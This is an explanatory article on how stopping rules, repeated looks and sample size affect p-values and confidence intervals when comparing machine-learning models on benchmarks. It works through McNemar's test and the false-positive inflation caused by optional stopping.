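# How p-values depend on stopping rules and sample size, and what this means for comparing models on benchmarks

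## What does a p-value say about two models on a benchmark?

A p-value is a probability that researchers use to judge whether a difference in their data could easily have come about by chance. People who build machine-learning models use it to compare them on benchmarks, which are sets of questions or tasks with known answers. The value depends on the results, but also on how many questions the researchers planned to ask and when they meant to stop. Running one more evaluation on a benchmark is often cheap, so a comparison is easier to extend on a whim than a clinical trial, where more data are slow and expensive to get.

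In *evalci* (2026), Chandrahas describes the dominant practice for comparing models on a benchmark as reporting one accuracy figure per model and declaring the higher one better, without testing whether the gap might be noise. Chandrahas then tested the gaps in a published ranking of nine language models on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark of 14,042 questions. Three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking, of 0.8, 1.0 and 1.3 points, were not significant after correcting for the 36 possible pairs of models. A team that finds a gap of this size can stop and report it, or it can check whether the gap holds by writing more questions or running both models on the same questions again.

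### The terms, with a benchmark as the example

An *item* is one question or task in a benchmark, and a *run* is one pass of a model over the benchmark. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so two runs of one model can differ. A *seed* is the number that fixes this randomness, or the randomness of a training process. Two runs can have similar totals but differ on many items. In *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026), Anthropic's model Opus 5 judged the same 18 flawed items twice. It rejected 9 in the first run and 8 in the second, but gave the same verdict both times on only 11.

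A benchmark score is an estimate of the model's *true accuracy*. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) defines true accuracy as the model's average score over a vast imagined population of possible questions, and treats the benchmark's questions as a random sample from it. People who write benchmarks often do not sample from any population, but the test relies on this assumption. If only these exact questions mattered and the models always gave the same answers, there would be no uncertainty in the gap between two scores, as Kotawala pointed out in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026).

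The *null hypothesis* is the claim under test, here that the two models have equal true accuracy. A *test statistic* is a single number, computed from the results, that grows as they move away from what the null hypothesis predicts. A common choice is the gap in accuracy divided by its typical chance variation. If the null hypothesis were true and someone repeated the whole evaluation many times, collecting fresh items in the same way each time, the values of the test statistic would form its *sampling distribution*. The *p-value* is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true and the data are collected as planned, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. It equals the share of the sampling distribution at or beyond the observed value.

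Researchers call a difference significant if the p-value falls below a *significance level*, or alpha, often 0.05. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, warn against confusing the two, because researchers should fix alpha in advance as part of the design, while the p-value is calculated from the data. The *false-positive rate*, or Type I error rate, is how often a procedure declares a difference when none exists. If all the assumptions of a test hold, this rate equals alpha or is close to it. *Power* is the probability that the test detects a true difference of a stated size. In Miller's worked example, an evaluation needs about 969 items to detect a three-point difference with 80% power at an alpha of 0.05, if the difference between the two models' scores on an item has a variance of 1/9.

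### A worked comparison on ARC-easy

*Not All Claims are Created Equal* (Sadeqi Azer, Khashabi and colleagues, 2019) compares two question-answering systems on ARC-easy, a benchmark of 2,376 school science questions. BERT, a language model from Google, answered 1,721 questions correctly (72.4%), and a system named Reading Strategies answered 1,637 (68.9%), a gap of 3.5 points.

Under the null hypothesis the two systems share one true accuracy, and the best estimate of it pools their answers: 3,358 correct out of 4,752, or 70.7%. With that accuracy and 2,376 items for each system, the gap between the two scores has a standard error (its typical chance variation) of

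√(0.7066 × 0.2934 × (1/2376 + 1/2376)) = 0.0132,

or 1.32 points. The test statistic z is the observed gap in units of the standard error, 0.0354 / 0.0132 = 2.68. With this many items the sampling distribution of z is very nearly the bell-shaped normal distribution centred on zero, and 0.37% of that distribution lies above 2.68. The p-value is therefore 0.0037. It is one-sided, which means that the calculation counted only results in which BERT leads. A researcher who would have been just as interested in a lead for Reading Strategies has to count both directions, which doubles the value to 0.0074.

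If the two systems were equally accurate and someone repeated the evaluation with new sets of 2,376 items, BERT would lead by at least 3.5 points in about 37 of every 10,000 repetitions. That figure includes leads larger than the 3.5 points actually observed.

The p-value of 0.0037 was calculated by assuming that the systems are equal, so it cannot be the probability that they are. Calculating that probability would also require an estimate of how plausible equality was before anyone saw the data. Suppose a laboratory tests 1,000 modifications of a model, of which 900 do nothing and 100 bring a real gain that the test has an 80% chance of detecting. At an alpha of 0.05, about 45 of the useless modifications and about 80 of the useful ones will produce significant results. More than a third of the significant results are then false positives, although every one of them has a p-value below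 0.05.

Trained people often misread p-values. Sadeqi Azer and colleagues surveyed 55 researchers in natural language processing, 86% of whom were at least fairly confident that they could interpret p-values. One question described an improvement from 38% to 45%, significant at the 0.01 level. The most popular answer was that the better classifier would win again in 99% of repetitions. The correct answer was that a seven-point margin has a probability of at most 0.01 if the two classifiers are equally good. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a systematic review of 55 studies, found similar misreadings widespread even among people with advanced statistical training.

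The p-value also doesn't measure the size of the gap. Wasserstein and Lazar (2016) include this among the six principles in *The ASA's Statement on p-Values*, published for the American Statistical Association. Estimating the size requires a confidence interval. Sadeqi Azer and colleagues give a 95% interval of 1.4 to 5.7 points, the range of true differences that the test would not reject. They used the one-sided cut-off of 1.645 standard errors. The more usual two-sided cut-off of 1.96 widens the range to about 0.9 to 6.1 points, so BERT's true lead might be less than a point, which many people would not count as a notable improvement.

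Some of the assumptions behind the p-value have nothing to do with either system. Greenland and colleagues explain that a p-value tests the entire statistical model, including assumptions about how the researchers collected and selected their data, and that a small value doesn't show which part is wrong. The ARC-easy calculation treated the sample size of 2,376 items as fixed in advance, which seems reasonable because the benchmark has exactly that many. But if someone had added items one at a time and stopped at 2,376 because the gap looked good, the same answers would call for a different p-value.

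### Why the comparison should go item by item

The ARC-easy calculation also wrongly treats the two scores as though the systems had answered separate sets of questions, when they answered the same ones. Dietterich (1998), in *Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms*, objected to this use of the test because two scores on one test set are not independent. An item that is hard for one model is usually hard for the other, so the scores tend to rise and fall together depending on which items are chosen. Part of this chance variation cancels when one score is subtracted from the other, but an unpaired test does not account for the cancellation.

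The remedy is to compare the models item by item. An item that only one model gets right is a *discordant item*. If only model A is right on b items and only model B is right on c items, the gap between their total scores is b − c, because the other items add equally to both. If the models are equally accurate, each discordant item is as likely to favour A as B, like the toss of a fair coin. *McNemar's test* compares the split between b and c with what a fair coin would produce.

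*Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) gives an example in which two methods attempt 20 items. Both succeed on 7, both fail on 4, the new method alone succeeds on 8, and the old method alone succeeds on 1. The null hypothesis is that each of the nine items on which they differ was equally likely to favour either method, which makes all 512 possible sequences of nine results equally likely. Nine of these sequences give the observed score of eight to one for the new method, one gives nine to nothing, and another ten give the same scores in favour of the old method. The two-sided p-value is therefore 20/512, or 0.039. It doesn't depend on the 11 items on which the methods agree, but it does include 11 sequences with scores other than the one observed.

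For larger counts, researchers usually approximate the coin-toss calculation by treating (b − c)² / (b + c) as following a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom. Some subtract 1 from the difference between b and c before squaring, to correct for counts being whole numbers. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) uses this correction.

Kotawala's reanalysis of two models on HellaSwag, a benchmark of 10,042 items, shows how much pairing matters. Gemma-7b scored 82.5% and Llama-3-8B scored 82.0%. They agreed on 9,498 items, and of the 544 discordant ones, 295 favoured gemma and 249 favoured Llama. The unpaired calculation from the ARC-easy example would give a z of 0.85 and a two-sided p-value of about 0.40. McNemar's test, which uses the pairing, gives 0.049 in its chi-squared form and 0.054 in its exact binomial form. These two values differ only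 because the chi-squared form is an approximation, but they fall on either side of the usual 0.05 threshold, so whether the gap is significant depends on which version someone picks. This pair illustrates why Wasserstein and Lazar warn against resting conclusions on whether a p-value passes a threshold.

For ARC-easy, the published totals give b − c = 84 but not b + c, and the p-value depends heavily on b + c. In the table, z is (b − c) / √(b + c), the square root of the uncorrected chi-squared statistic.

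| Discordant items | BERT alone right / Reading Strategies alone right | z | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 242 / 158 | 4.20 | 0.00001 |
| 986 | 535 / 451 | 2.68 | 0.0037 |
| 1,394 (the most possible) | 739 / 655 | 2.25 | 0.012 |

The middle row is roughly what one would expect if the two systems' successes were independent, and it reproduces the original result. The true p-value is smaller if the systems mostly fail on the same items, and larger only if they have opposite strengths. Dietterich simulated opposite strengths with two algorithms of equal overall error, each weak on the half of the population where the other was strong. The unpaired test produced too many false positives in some settings. On real learning algorithms, its false-positive rate was acceptable but its power was low, as one would expect if real algorithms fail on the same items.

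Language models seem to follow the second pattern. Across 40 comparisons on a public leaderboard, Kotawala found that an unpaired test needs a median of 2.15 times as many items as a paired one for the same power. However, pairing does not always change which differences are significant. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) compared six small models on 1,497 shared items and found five of the fifteen pairs significant at 0.05 with or without pairing. Pairing did lower the p-value of a single test of whether all six models were equal, from 0.013 to 0.0005.

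McNemar's test compares two particular trained models. Dietterich noted that it does not directly measure variation from the choice of training data or from randomness inside the learning algorithm. To show that one training method beats another, a team would have to train models with each one more than once.

### Deciding when to stop

A *stopping rule*, stated or not, determines when data collection ends. "Run each model once on all 2,376 items" is a stopping rule, and so is "keep adding items until the p-value drops below 0.05 or the budget runs out". The *stopping intention* is the rule the experimenter had in mind, including what they would have done if the results had been different, and it may be unwritten. A *look* is a check of the results so far after which the experimenter could stop. *Optional stopping* means deciding, after seeing the results so far, whether to collect more data.

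A team that runs another thousand items because its p-value was 0.08 is engaging in optional stopping. Sadeqi Azer and colleagues note that researchers can keep doing this until they reach significance without intending to cheat. A reader who sees only the final table cannot tell that this happened, which is one reason Wasserstein and Lazar ask researchers to disclose all their decisions about data collection.

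The p-value for a given accuracy gap between two models depends on the stopping rule, because the rule determines which other results could have occurred and which of them count as at least as extreme as the observed one. It also depends on the sample size, because the same gap yields a smaller p-value when it is measured on more items.

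## How can the same results give two different p-values?

Suppose a team is deciding whether to replace its current model, B, with a new one, A. It gives both models new questions one at a time and counts the discordant items, which only one model answers correctly. The team stops when A has won 9 of these and B has won 3. Under the null hypothesis, each discordant item is a fair coin toss, as in McNemar's test. Since the team wants to know whether A is better, the p-value is the probability under the null of a result at least as good for A as 9–3, and it depends on why the team stopped.

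Perhaps the team decided beforehand to collect exactly 12 disagreements. The possible scores then run from 12–0 to 0–12, and 12 tosses can fall in 4,096 equally likely sequences. A wins at least 9 tosses in 299 of these sequences (220 with 9 wins, 66 with 10, 12 with 11, and 1 with 12), so the p-value is 299/4096, or 0.073.

Or perhaps the team had decided to end the trial as soon as the new model had lost three times. B's total would then always have been 3, and only A's could vary. The scores at least as good for A as the observed one are 9–3, 10–3, 11–3 and so on. A collects 9 or more wins before B's third exactly when B wins no more than 2 of the first 11 disagreements. That happens in 1 + 11 + 55 = 67 of 2,048 sequences, so the p-value is 67/2048, or 0.033.

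| Plan | Scores at least as good for A as 9–3, with their probabilities under the null hypothesis | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Stop after 12 disagreements | 9–3 (0.0537), 10–2 (0.0161), 11–1 (0.0029), 12–0 (0.0002) | 0.073 |
| Stop at B's third win | 9–3 (0.0134), 10–3 (0.0081), 11–3 (0.0048), 12–3 (0.0028), all higher scores for A (0.0037) | 0.033 |

Only 9–3, the score the team saw, is on both lists. Even that score has a different probability under each plan, because a trial that stops at B's third win must end with a win for B, which rules out three quarters of the 220 possible orders. With an alpha of 0.05, the team would call A significantly better under one plan but not the other, although the questions and answers are the same.

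Different plans can give the same p-value. If the team had planned to stop at A's ninth win, and A had won the last item, we would count the scores 9–0, 9–1, 9–2 and 9–3. Their probabilities again add up to 299/4096, because A gets its ninth win by the twelfth disagreement exactly when it wins at least 9 of the first 12.

### The plan as part of the definition

Kruschke, in *Doing Bayesian Data Analysis*, writes the plan into the formula for the p-value:

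p = P(D<sub>θ,I</sub> ⪰ D<sub>actual</sub> | θ, I)

Here θ is the value of the unknown quantity under the null hypothesis, such as a 0.5 chance of heads. D is a summary of a result, such as the share of heads, and ⪰ means "at least as extreme as". I is the experimenter's intention about when to stop and which tests to run. I appears on both sides of the bar because it determines which results are possible and how probable each one is. Kruschke notes that most introductory textbooks leave I out, which makes it look as though a set of data has only one p-value.

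For z successes in N tries, the two plans in the benchmark example correspond to two formulas:

- N fixed in advance (the *binomial* distribution): P(z) = C(N, z) θ<sup>z</sup> (1 − θ)<sup>N − z</sup>
- z fixed in advance (often called the *negative binomial* distribution): P(N) = (z/N) C(N, z) θ<sup>z</sup> (1 − θ)<sup>N − z</sup>

C(N, z) is the number of ways to place z successes among N tries, and the extra factor z/N is the fraction of those orders that end with a success. If we treat B's wins as successes, the factor is 3/12, which reduces the 220 orders to 55. The factor does not depend on θ, so the two likelihoods are proportional. This matters in the dispute over whether a researcher's intentions should count.

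In Kruschke's example, a coin comes up heads 7 times in 24 flips, and the last flip is a head. If the assistant flipping it had planned to stop after 24 flips, the one-sided p-value is 0.032. If she had planned to stop at the seventh head, it is 0.017. Kruschke's cutoff is 2.5% in each direction, so we would reject the hypothesis that the coin is fair only if she had planned to stop at the seventh head.

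The intention to run other tests also changes the p-value. Suppose the experimenter planned to test a second coin with 24 flips of its own. A false alarm could then come from either coin, so the p-value for the first rises from 0.032 to 0.063. If the plan was only 12 flips for the second coin, it rises to 0.103, because extreme proportions of heads are more likely in fewer flips. The p-value changes even if nobody flips the second coin, since the calculation uses only the plan. Similarly, a team that had planned to test another new model against B, also over 12 disagreements, would have to report 1 − (1 − 0.073)² = 0.141 for A's 9–3 result.

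In a two-sided test, "at least as extreme" can be defined in more than one way. Kruschke doubles the one-sided value, which gives 0.146 for 9–3 with 12 disagreements planned and 0.065 with a stop at B's third win, both above 0.05. Another convention is to count every result at least as far from the expected one in either direction. If the trial stops at B's third win, A should win 3 items on average under the null hypothesis. The observed 9 is six more than that, and A can't win six fewer than 3, so the two-sided value is the same as the one-sided value, 0.033.

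Phenomenal World's *Can you bias a coin?* gives a two-sided example in which 14 heads and 6 tails are not significant if the plan was to flip 20 times, but are significant if it was to flip until the sixth tail. The p-values are 0.115 and 0.032 when extremeness is measured by distance from the expected number of heads. Doubling the one-sided p-value instead would raise the smaller one to 0.064. The plan changes the p-value under either convention, but whether the change crosses 0.05 can depend on the convention.

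### What happens when the calculation does not match the plan

Both p-values for 9–3 are correct for their own plans. As Phenomenal World points out, a test whose p-value fits the stopping rule rejects a true null hypothesis no more often than alpha allows, whatever the rule is. In the benchmark example, a team that stops after 12 disagreements and uses the matching formula needs at least 10–2 for significance, which happens by luck 1.9% of the time. A team that stops at B's third win and uses the formula for that rule declares A better at 9–3 or higher, which happens by luck 3.3% of the time. Both rates are well below 5% because scores are whole numbers and no cut-off gives exactly 5%.

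The guarantee can fail if the team collects data under one plan but calculates the p-value for another. Suppose it always collects 12 disagreements but uses the calculation for stopping at B's third win. It will then declare A better at 9–3, 10–2, 11–1 and 12–0, which together have a probability of 7.3% when the models are equally good. If the team instead stops at B's third win but calculates as if it had fixed the total, it will declare A better only if A has at least 10 wins when it stops. This happens 1.9% of the time when the models are equally good, so the test is stricter than it needs to be and misses more real improvements.

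The numbers 9 and 3 come from *Inference for a Bernoulli process (a Bayesian view)*, in which Lindley and Phillips (1976) criticised significance tests. They wrote that the significance of a result "depends heavily on what other results could have been achieved". Ecologists know the example in another form, which Kubiak (2014) takes from a textbook by McCarthy in *A Frequentist Solution to Lindley & Phillips’ Stopping Rule Problem*. A researcher checks the pouches of 12 koala mothers and finds 3 male young and 9 female. The p-value for a shortage of males is 0.073 if the researcher had planned to check 12 mothers and 0.033 if the researcher had planned to stop at the third male.

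Kubiak disputes that the evidence is the same in both cases. A researcher who stops at the third male uses the fact that the twelfth animal was male, while one who stops at 12 animals uses only the totals. The order doesn't matter for a hypothesis about the proportion of males, so Kubiak prefers the calculation with 12 fixed, even for data that someone else collected under an unknown rule. For 9–3 this is the cautious choice, since applying it to data collected by stopping at the third male lowers the false-positive rate from 3.3% to 1.9%. But it isn't safe for every stopping plan. If a team tests its results repeatedly and stops at the first significant one, the fixed-total calculation gives a false-positive rate well above alpha.

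### Stopping when the time or the budget runs out

According to the passage Kruschke quotes from Lindley and Phillips, the tossing continued until the tosser's wife announced that coffee was ready, which fits neither of these plans. The paper adds that it is unclear how to run a significance test in such a case. Many evaluations end similarly, when the money or computing time runs out. Neither the total nor the number of wins is fixed in advance, so the sample size is random, and a p-value has to allow for the other sizes that might have come up.

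Suppose the team's budget pays for a certain number of questions, on which the models might disagree 10, 11, 12, 13 or 14 times, each with the same probability. To do at least as well as 9–3, A must win three quarters of the disagreements or more. For each total, the probability of that is:

| Disagreements | Wins that A needs | Probability if the models are equally good |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 0.055 |
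| 11 | 9 | 0.033 |
| 12 | 9 | 0.073 |
| 13 | 10 | 0.046 |
| 14 | 11 | 0.029 |

The p-value is the average of the last column, 0.047. It is lower than the 0.073 for a fixed total because 12 is the only one of these totals at which A can win exactly three quarters, and at every other total A has to win slightly more than that. If the budget had been smaller, with 8 to 12 disagreements equally likely, the same 9–3 result would have a p-value of 0.079. The team would therefore need to know how likely each possible number of disagreements was to calculate this p-value.

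Kruschke does the same for the coin, modeling the number of flips with a Poisson distribution, a standard model for the number of events in a fixed time. If the assistant stopped after two minutes and would make 24 flips on average in that time, the p-value for 7 heads in 24 flips would be 0.024. If each flip took about six seconds, the average would be 20 flips, and the p-value for the same result would be 0.035. Kruschke says no model of the sample size is uniquely correct, because real limits on data collection vary so much.

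Limits on the number of participants can push the p-value either way. Kruschke's blog post *Sampling Distributions of t When Stopping Intention is Threshold Duration* (2012) considers a study that recruits for a fixed period and gets two groups of 8 people. The study compares them with a t-test, which divides the difference between the group averages by an estimate of its chance variation. If the room seats at most 16 people, some of the imagined repetitions have fewer than 16, which makes extreme values of t more common, so t has to be larger to reach significance. If the session goes ahead only with at least 16 people, some of the imagined repetitions have more than 16, and a smaller t is enough.

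Statisticians can deal with a random sample size more simply by treating it as fixed in advance. Kruschke quotes Anscombe, who wrote in 1954 that this is always legitimate as long as the number of observations does not depend on the observations themselves. If the test errs at most 5% of the time at each possible sample size, it errs at most 5% of the time overall. McNemar's test already relies on this. Nobody planned for 544 disagreements between gemma and Llama on HellaSwag, but that number carries no information about which model won them, so the test treats it as fixed.

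Kruschke replies that Anscombe called this legitimate but not the only legitimate choice, and that treating the number of heads as fixed would also lead to 5% false alarms in the long run. Kruschke is right about the time limit, where 0.073 and 0.047 are both valid p-values for 9–3. The claim about the number of heads holds only if the experimenter really did stop at that number, as the 7.3% false-positive rate in the mismatched calculation shows. So under Anscombe's argument, a team can stop when the budget runs out and still use an ordinary test, but more than one p-value is valid.

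### Confidence intervals depend on the plan too

Researchers sometimes recommend confidence intervals as a replacement for p-values, but an interval depends on the plan in the same way. The interval holds the values of θ that a two-sided test would not reject, so a plan that changes the p-value for each candidate value also changes which values survive. Kruschke gives the intervals for the coin's chance of heads after 7 heads in 24 flips:

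| Plan | One-sided p-value for a fair coin | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Stop at 24 flips | 0.032 | 0.126 to 0.511 |
| Stop at the seventh head | 0.017 | 0.126 to 0.484 |
| Stop when the time is up (24 flips on average) | 0.024 | 0.135 to 0.497 |

Only the interval for 24 planned flips includes 0.5. The first two plans give the same lower limit because that limit depends on the probability of getting at least as many heads as the assistant saw, and getting 7 or more heads in 24 flips is the same event as reaching the seventh head by flip 24.

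In the benchmark example, the interval for A's true share of the disagreements runs from 43% to 95% if the team planned to collect 12 disagreements, and from 48% to 95% if it planned to stop at B's third win. The choice of plan moves the lower end by about five points, which is small next to the width of either interval. Having only 12 disagreements is a bigger concern for this comparison.

### Which plan do machine-learning researchers have?

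Benavoli, Corani and colleagues (2016) apply this point to machine learning in *Time for a Change*. A test on n observations assumes that the researchers meant to collect exactly n, but machine-learning researchers comparing two algorithms typically use all the datasets available, and no standard test models that intention. Benavoli and colleagues say that researchers never correct for this, because it is hard to formalise an intention and work out its sampling distribution. Their example compares two classifiers, programs that sort cases into categories, on 54 datasets from the website of WEKA, a machine-learning software package. The collection might have held 40 or 70 datasets in another year.

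For most comparisons of this kind, Anscombe's argument is sufficient. If the number of datasets is unrelated to which classifier wins, treating 54 as fixed keeps the false-positive rate at or below alpha, as long as the test's other assumptions hold. But if the researchers looked for more datasets because the first 40 gave a p-value of 0.08, the number of datasets depends on the results and the argument no longer applies.

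## How much do repeated looks raise the false-positive rate?

Suppose a team compares a new model with its current one on benchmark items that arrive in equal batches. After each batch, it tests all the results so far at an alpha of 0.05, and it stops at the first significant result. If the models are equally accurate, the first look produces a false positive 5% of the time. In the other 95% of cases, the team collects another batch and tests again, and some of those cases become false positives too. More looks can only raise the overall false-positive rate, because a team that stops at a false positive never collects the data that might correct it.

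The size of the rise depends on how much data the looks share. After two batches of equal size, the test statistic is

z = (z<sub>1</sub> + z<sub>2</sub>) / √2

where z<sub>1</sub> and z<sub>2</sub> are the values that each batch would give by itself. If the first look gave a two-sided p-value of 0.08, z<sub>1</sub> is 1.75. To push the combined z past the cut-off of 1.96, the second batch needs a z<sub>2</sub> above 1.96 × √2 − 1.75 = 1.02, which happens 15% of the time when the models are equally accurate. If the first p-value was 0.50, z<sub>1</sub> is 0.67 and the second batch has to exceed 2.10, which happens about 2% of the time. So a team that doubles its data after a p-value of 0.08 and tests everything again runs a 15% risk of a false positive, although its test has an alpha of 5%.

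The test after one batch gives a false positive 5% of the time, and so does the test after two, averaged over all possible first results. But the two tests share half their data, so a fluke in the first batch tends to affect both, and both give false positives 1.7% of the time. The probability that at least one does is therefore 5 + 5 − 1.7 = 8.3%. If the team had tested the second batch on its own, both tests would give false positives only 0.25% of the time, and the total would be 9.75%. According to the textbook chapter *Sequential Analysis*, this overlap is why repeated looks raise the false-positive rate more slowly than independent tests do.

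In 1969, Armitage, McPherson and Rowe calculated the rates for longer series of looks. Later texts still use their figures, including Sanborn and Hills's *The Frequentist Implications of Optional Stopping on Bayesian Hypothesis Tests*. The last column of the table shows what would happen if each look tested only the new batch.

| Looks | False-positive rate, testing all the data so far | False-positive rate, testing only the new batch |
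|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | about 8% | 9.8% |
| 5 | 14.2% | 22.6% |
| 10 | about 19% | 40.1% |
| 100 | 37.4% | 99.4% |
| 1,000 | 53.0% | practically 100% |

These rates assume equal batches, normally distributed data and a two-sided test at 5%. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) reached nearly the same figure by simulating 20,000 trials that compared two groups of pupils who did not differ. Tests were run after every 10 pupils per group, up to 1,000, and the difference was significant at some point in 37.6% of trials. According to the review, repeated testing has no single false-positive rate because the inflation depends on the number and spacing of the looks. Stricter thresholds can bring the rate back to 5%, for example 0.029 at each of two looks.

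### Looks at right and wrong answers

Benchmark items are often scored as right or wrong, which lowers the false-positive rates when a team starts looking very early. Suppose a team runs the exact form of McNemar's test after every discordant item and stops at the first significant result, or after ten discordant items if there is none. None of the first five looks can be significant, because even a score of 5–0 has a two-sided p-value of 0.0625. The first score that can be significant is 6–0, which one model or the other reaches with probability 2/64. The only other way to get a significant result is to reach 8–1 with the single loss among the first six items, which has probability 12/512. The false-positive rate is the sum of these probabilities, 28/512, or 5.5%.

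That is close to 5%, but it should be compared with the rate for a team that waits for ten discordant items and tests once. That team needs a score of at least 9–1, which happens by luck only 2.1% of the time, so looking after every item more than doubles the rate. Ludbrook's *Interim analyses of data as they accumulate in laboratory experimentation* gives Armitage and colleagues' rates for longer series of this kind, which are 10.7% after 20 pairs, 17.1% after 50 and 22.7% after 100, compared with 37.4% for 100 looks at normally distributed data. Once each batch contains dozens of discordant items, the difference from normally distributed data mostly disappears and the rates in the table apply.

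### Sampling to a foregone conclusion

If a team can keep adding data and testing indefinitely, the false-positive rate tends to 100%. Suppose the team looks again only when it has 100 times as many items as at its previous look. The old items then make up 1% of the total, and the new test statistic is 0.1 times the old one plus 0.995 times the one for the new items. Whatever the old value was, the new one has at least a 4.9% chance of falling outside ±1.96. Each look is almost a fresh test, so the probability of having had no false positive shrinks by about 5% each time and approaches zero. A stricter fixed threshold slows this but doesn't prevent it.

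The *law of the iterated logarithm*, a theorem in probability, describes the same behaviour more exactly. If the null hypothesis is true, the running z keeps returning to values close to √(2 ln ln n), where n is the number of observations and ln is the natural logarithm. This quantity grows without limit, so z eventually crosses any fixed threshold. But it grows extremely slowly, from 1.97 at a thousand observations to 2.29 at a million and 2.46 at a billion.

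*Some Aspects of the Sequential Design of Experiments* (Robbins, 1952) uses the law to show how an "unscrupulous experimenter" could mislead an unwary statistician. With a sample size fixed in advance, a cut-off of 3.09 standard errors gives a false positive about once in a thousand experiments. An experimenter who can keep sampling until the result passes that cut-off is certain to get a false positive eventually. Robbins added that this can happen without dishonesty, since the experimenter and the statistician "are often the same person". He also cited Feller, who suggested in 1940 that some striking results in card-guessing experiments on extrasensory perception might have come from stopping at favourable moments. Anscombe discussed the problem in 1954, and statisticians now call the practice *sampling to a foregone conclusion*.

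Few people can sample long enough to guarantee a significant result, but repeated looks are easy when data arrive continuously, as they often do in large online studies. Molitor, Gosciak and Lindon (2026) warn in *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* that researchers in such studies may be tempted to stop once their results look "significant enough", which can greatly raise the false-positive rate.

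Robbins suggested limiting the damage by agreeing on a smallest and a largest sample size, and worked out how much protection this gives. Suppose z passes the cut-off a at some look. The final test includes all the data from that look, so it has a fair chance of being significant as well. But the final test is significant only 5% of the time if the null hypothesis is true, so early crossings can't be much more common than that. For a one-sided test, this gives

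false-positive rate ≤ [1 − Φ(a)] / [1 − Φ(a(√λ − 1)/√(λ − 1))]

where λ is the largest sample size divided by the smallest and Φ(x) is the share of the normal distribution below x. With a cut-off of 1.645, which corresponds to an alpha of 5%, the rate is at most 20% if the largest sample is twice the smallest, 42% if it is ten times the smallest, and 73% if it is a hundred times. These limits hold however many times the team looks in between. They are upper limits, so the actual rates are lower, but they show that what matters is how far the sample can grow after the first look.

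### Adding a little more data

Most researchers who stop optionally do so on a smaller scale. In *False-Positive Psychology*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) simulated a researcher who runs a t-test on 20 observations in each of two groups and, if the result is not significant, adds 10 observations per group and tests once more. Both groups came from the same distribution, so every significant result was a false positive. The false-positive rate was 7.7% at an alpha of 0.05 and 1.6% at an alpha of 0.01, more than 50% above alpha in both cases. Simmons and colleagues had found in conversation that many researchers thought the effect was trivial.

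They then let the researcher continue to 50 observations per group, testing at regular intervals and stopping at the first significant result.

| Observations added per group between tests | First test at 10 per group | First test at 20 per group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.1% | 16.3% |
| 5 | 17.0% | 13.3% |
| 10 | 14.3% | 11.5% |
| 20 | 12.7% | 10.4% |

Starting later lowers the false-positive rate, as expected from Robbins's formula, because the sample can then grow to only 2.5 times its initial size instead of five times. Other kinds of flexibility raise it. For the single top-up, the rate rose from 7.7% to 14.4% when the researcher could also choose between two correlated outcome measures or their average. A team that picks whichever of two benchmark metrics looks better has a similar problem.

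Reinagel (2023) argues in *Is N-Hacking Ever OK?* that the simulations used to condemn top-ups assume unrealistically persistent researchers. In one of her simulations, laboratories started with 8 observations per group and added 4 at a time until they reached significance or 1,000 observations. The false-positive rate was 43%, but over half of the laboratories reached 1,000, and three quarters of them continued at some point after a p-value above 0.9. In a second simulation, researchers added data only when the p-value was between 0.05 and 0.10, and never exceeded 32 observations per group. This raised the rate to only 6.25%.

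The false-positive rate is limited because a laboratory gives up if its first p-value is above 0.10. If the null hypothesis is true, only 5% of experiments land between 0.05 and 0.10. Reinagel argues that no more than half of these should become significant, because new data are more likely to shrink a chance difference than to enlarge it. That puts the total false-positive rate at 7.5% or less. Adding data also raised the power to detect a difference of one standard deviation from 46% to 58%, compared with 56% for a fixed sample of 9 per group with the same false-positive rate.

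Reinagel's defence depends on researchers giving up at a p-value of 0.11 and stopping at 32 observations. Laboratories that work with mice have good reasons to do both. A team that can generate another thousand model answers overnight has much less reason to, and may behave more like the stubborn laboratories. In *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing*, Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues (2026) tried out early stopping on a public leaderboard of vision-language models. They warn that repeatedly checking results and acting on them invalidates ordinary p-values and confidence intervals there too.

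### How researchers decide to stop

Sanborn and Hills cite a survey by John, Loewenstein and Prelec in which 58% of researchers admitted to collecting more data after checking whether their results were significant, and 22% to stopping early because they had found what they were looking for. They also mention an experiment in which 314 researchers, nearly half of them psychologists, played the role of an experimenter running simulated studies on a limited budget to earn promotion or tenure. Before each study they could choose to watch the p-value as the data came in, or to look only after collecting 20 or 50 subjects per group. They chose to watch about half the time.

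The p-values clearly influenced whether participants kept collecting data. Among those who were watching the p-values and saw 0.11 followed by 0.06, more than 80% continued, compared with only 45% when the second value was 0.14. Overall, 57% of participants consistently stopped based on high or low p-values, and 15% consistently kept to a sample size chosen in advance, although 42% said they did so in their own research. The size of the budget did not significantly affect how many subjects they ran at first. The participants were volunteers playing a game, so these shares may overstate how often researchers use p-values to decide when to stop real studies.

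Some participants kept collecting data after a significant result, perhaps to see whether it would last, but this does not solve the problem. Simulations that accompanied the experiment started with 10 observations per group and added 10 at a time, up to 100. When sampling stopped only after two significant results, the false-positive rate was still 12%.

### Stopping early exaggerates the difference

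Optional stopping also distorts the estimate of how much better one model is. Suppose that A is one point more accurate than B, and that the team looks after 1,000 items and again after 2,000. With Miller's variance of 1/9 for the difference between two models' scores on an item, the standard error at the first look is 1.05 points. The observed lead must then be at least 2.07 points to be significant, about twice the true lead. About 16% of teams would stop there with A ahead, and they would report an average lead of 2.6 points.

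Teams that continue to 2,000 items report 0.85 points on average, which is slightly too low because the teams with the luckiest samples have already stopped. The average over all teams is about 1.1 points, so the overall bias is small, but the results that teams announce as significant after stopping early are badly wrong.

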